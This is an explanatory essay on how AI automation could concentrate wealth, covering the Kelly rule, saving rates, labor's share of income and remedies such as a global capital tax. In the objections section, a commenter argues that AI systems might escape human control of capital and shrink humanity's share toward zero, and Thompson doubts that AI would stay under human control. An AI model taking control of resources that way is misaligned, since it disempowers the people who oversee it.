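New companies currently change who is richest. Nine of the ten richest Americans largely made their own fortunes, according to Slow Boring's *The triumph of capital*, and the tenth, Jim Walton, is an heir to Walmart. Employees of new companies can also become rich. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, when the offer price was $83.

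If an AI founded the next such company, the gains would go to whoever owned the AI. Anthropic is an early, partial example. According to Randall, its prospectus says that its Claude models lead about a quarter of its model research tasks. But the company still had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, and nearly all of them are millionaires by one estimate that Cameron cites. If anyone could rent an AI founder, competition between new companies might also keep each one's profits low.

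Old fortunes would not earn higher returns just because humans stopped founding companies. Walton's wealth grew nearly sevenfold, from $21.1 billion in 2011 to about $144 billion. *The triumph of capital* calculates that $1 million in an S&P 500 index fund at the start of 2012 would have grown to about $6 million, not counting dividends. One of the largest inherited fortunes in America therefore grew at about the same rate as a fund that anyone could buy. Without new founders to overtake them, heirs like Walton would stay at the top even if they earned no higher returns than other investors.

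### Risk and saving with identical advice

Two people with the same advice and the same investments to choose from could still end up with very different fortunes, because one takes more risk. The Kelly rule, a formula from gambling, gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as the stake. The gambler starts with $100, makes 100 bets and wins 60 of them:

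| Share of money staked each time | Average gain per bet | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $240 |
| 20% | 4% | $749 |
| 50% | 10% | $3 |

For a bet like this, the Kelly rule is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20%. Staking half the money raises the average gain, but a loss then halves the gambler's wealth, while a win adds only 50%.

For shares, the Kelly rule gives the same answer as the Merton–Samuelson model with a risk aversion of 1. In the earlier example with a 5-point premium, an investor following the rule would put 125% of their savings into shares, borrowing the extra 25%. Their wealth would typically grow about 4.1% a year, compared with about 2.7% for an investor with a risk aversion of 3. If both started with the same amount, the Kelly investor would typically have four times as much after 100 years.

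Trammell and Patel conclude from this that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. At the growth rates above, a group that started with a tenth of all wealth would need more than 300 years to own nine-tenths of it. The rule also doesn't suit everyone. The investor with a risk aversion of 3 would dislike the larger swings more than they would enjoy the faster growth.

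Differences in saving also make fortunes diverge, and high returns again magnify the effect. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes, and one spends a tenth of their investment income while the other spends half. If both earn 4%, compounded continuously, their fortunes grow at 3.6% and 2%, and after 30 years the first is 1.6 times as large as the second. If both earn 20%, their fortunes grow at 18% and 10%, and the first is 11 times as large.

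Many old fortunes have shrunk because heirs spent them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen less often as families set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. In the interview, Imas replied that most people eventually have enough and then spend their money on status or philanthropy, as earlier industrialists did when they built libraries. Patel answered that even if only a few people wanted just to accumulate, their fortunes would outgrow everyone else's. Imas did not dispute that this could happen.

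### Whether the world would look like this

The most basic objection is that humans might not keep control of capital. A commenter on the essay, citing *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital and that AI systems would know better than people which kinds to own. Humanity's share could then fall towards zero, and differences between rich and poor investors would hardly matter. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter *Stratechery*, also finds it odd to assume that such powerful AI would remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, by betterthanrandom, quotes Thompson's passage and adds that voters would probably demand redistribution long before full automation.

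In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. He argues that capital keeps growing only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress raises that threshold by making old machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn at least 33% a year. For labor's share to reach zero, new machines would have to keep meeting that threshold forever, no matter how much capital already existed. Otherwise capital would stop growing, and workers might still receive 30% or 40% of all income.

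Albrecht's reply is about how income is divided between capital and labor, so it doesn't rule out a gap in returns between rich and poor investors, but it does make that gap less dangerous. If investors earned only about 3% after depreciation on their machines, a manager who kept a fifth of the profits would reduce their return by 0.6 percentage points, and people could still build savings from their wages.

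Demand for human work might also survive in a world where machines can do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, gives an example in which people value two kinds of goods, those that machines make and those that need a human, such as concerts:

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−machine-made goods)) + (1 − e^(−human-made goods))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human-made goods, but each extra unit adds less. If the supply of human-made goods stays at 1 unit and prices match what an extra unit is worth to buyers, labor receives about 9% of all spending when there is 1 unit of machine-made goods. Labor's share rises to 52% at 5 units and 99% at 10, when another machine-made unit is worth almost nothing to buyers.

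Trammell doubts that this would happen in practice. Some people might never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Many things besides human work, such as natural beaches, would stay scarce. Time is limited too, so people might give up concerts for better machine-made entertainment even if the concerts were free.

Nobody knows when full automation would arrive. The essay cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers put a 25% chance on machines being able to do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. The survey predates much of the recent progress in AI, so these dates may be too late.

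### Making returns more equal

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital as their main remedy. Albrecht objects that people would respond by saving less until their after-tax return recovered, which would leave workers with fewer machines and lower wages. The fall in wages would matter less once wages were a negligible part of income, but it could do harm during the transition.

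The essay also proposes ways to narrow the gap in returns itself, such as helping small investors pool their money so they can earn what large investors do. The pooled fund would have to charge low fees. If private companies returned 50% and listed ones 42%, a manager who kept a fifth of the profits would leave savers with 40%, less than they could earn by investing in listed companies themselves.

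Governments could also let some banks invest deposits more freely, so that people who have only savings accounts benefit from faster-growing assets. Trammell and Patel accept that this might require stronger deposit insurance, which amounts to a subsidy. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its own money puts $50 billion into companies that lose half their value. The bank's own money covers $10 billion of the $25 billion loss, and the insurer has to cover the other $15 billion. Depositors would earn more in good years partly because the insurer bore some of the risk.

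A third option is to encourage fast-growing companies to go public by relaxing the rules for listed companies, tightening them for private ones or taxing the two differently. If a company earned 10% a year on its capital and paid 20% tax when listed but 25% when private, its owners would keep 8% if it were listed and 7.5% if it were private. Listing would then be worthwhile if being public cost less than 0.5% of the company's capital a year. The essay mentions a more extreme proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge leading AI projects into a few large listed companies that governments would regulate like utilities.

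None of these measures would help the roughly 25% of Americans who have no wealth to invest. In the June interview with Patel, Trammell suggested that a government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares and give them to everyone. Imas calls this kind of policy universal basic capital and thinks the main difficulty is choosing the shares, since today's leading AI company could fail and an unknown robotics firm could take its place. Buying every listed company would avoid that choice, but the new shareholders would still miss any growth before companies listed.
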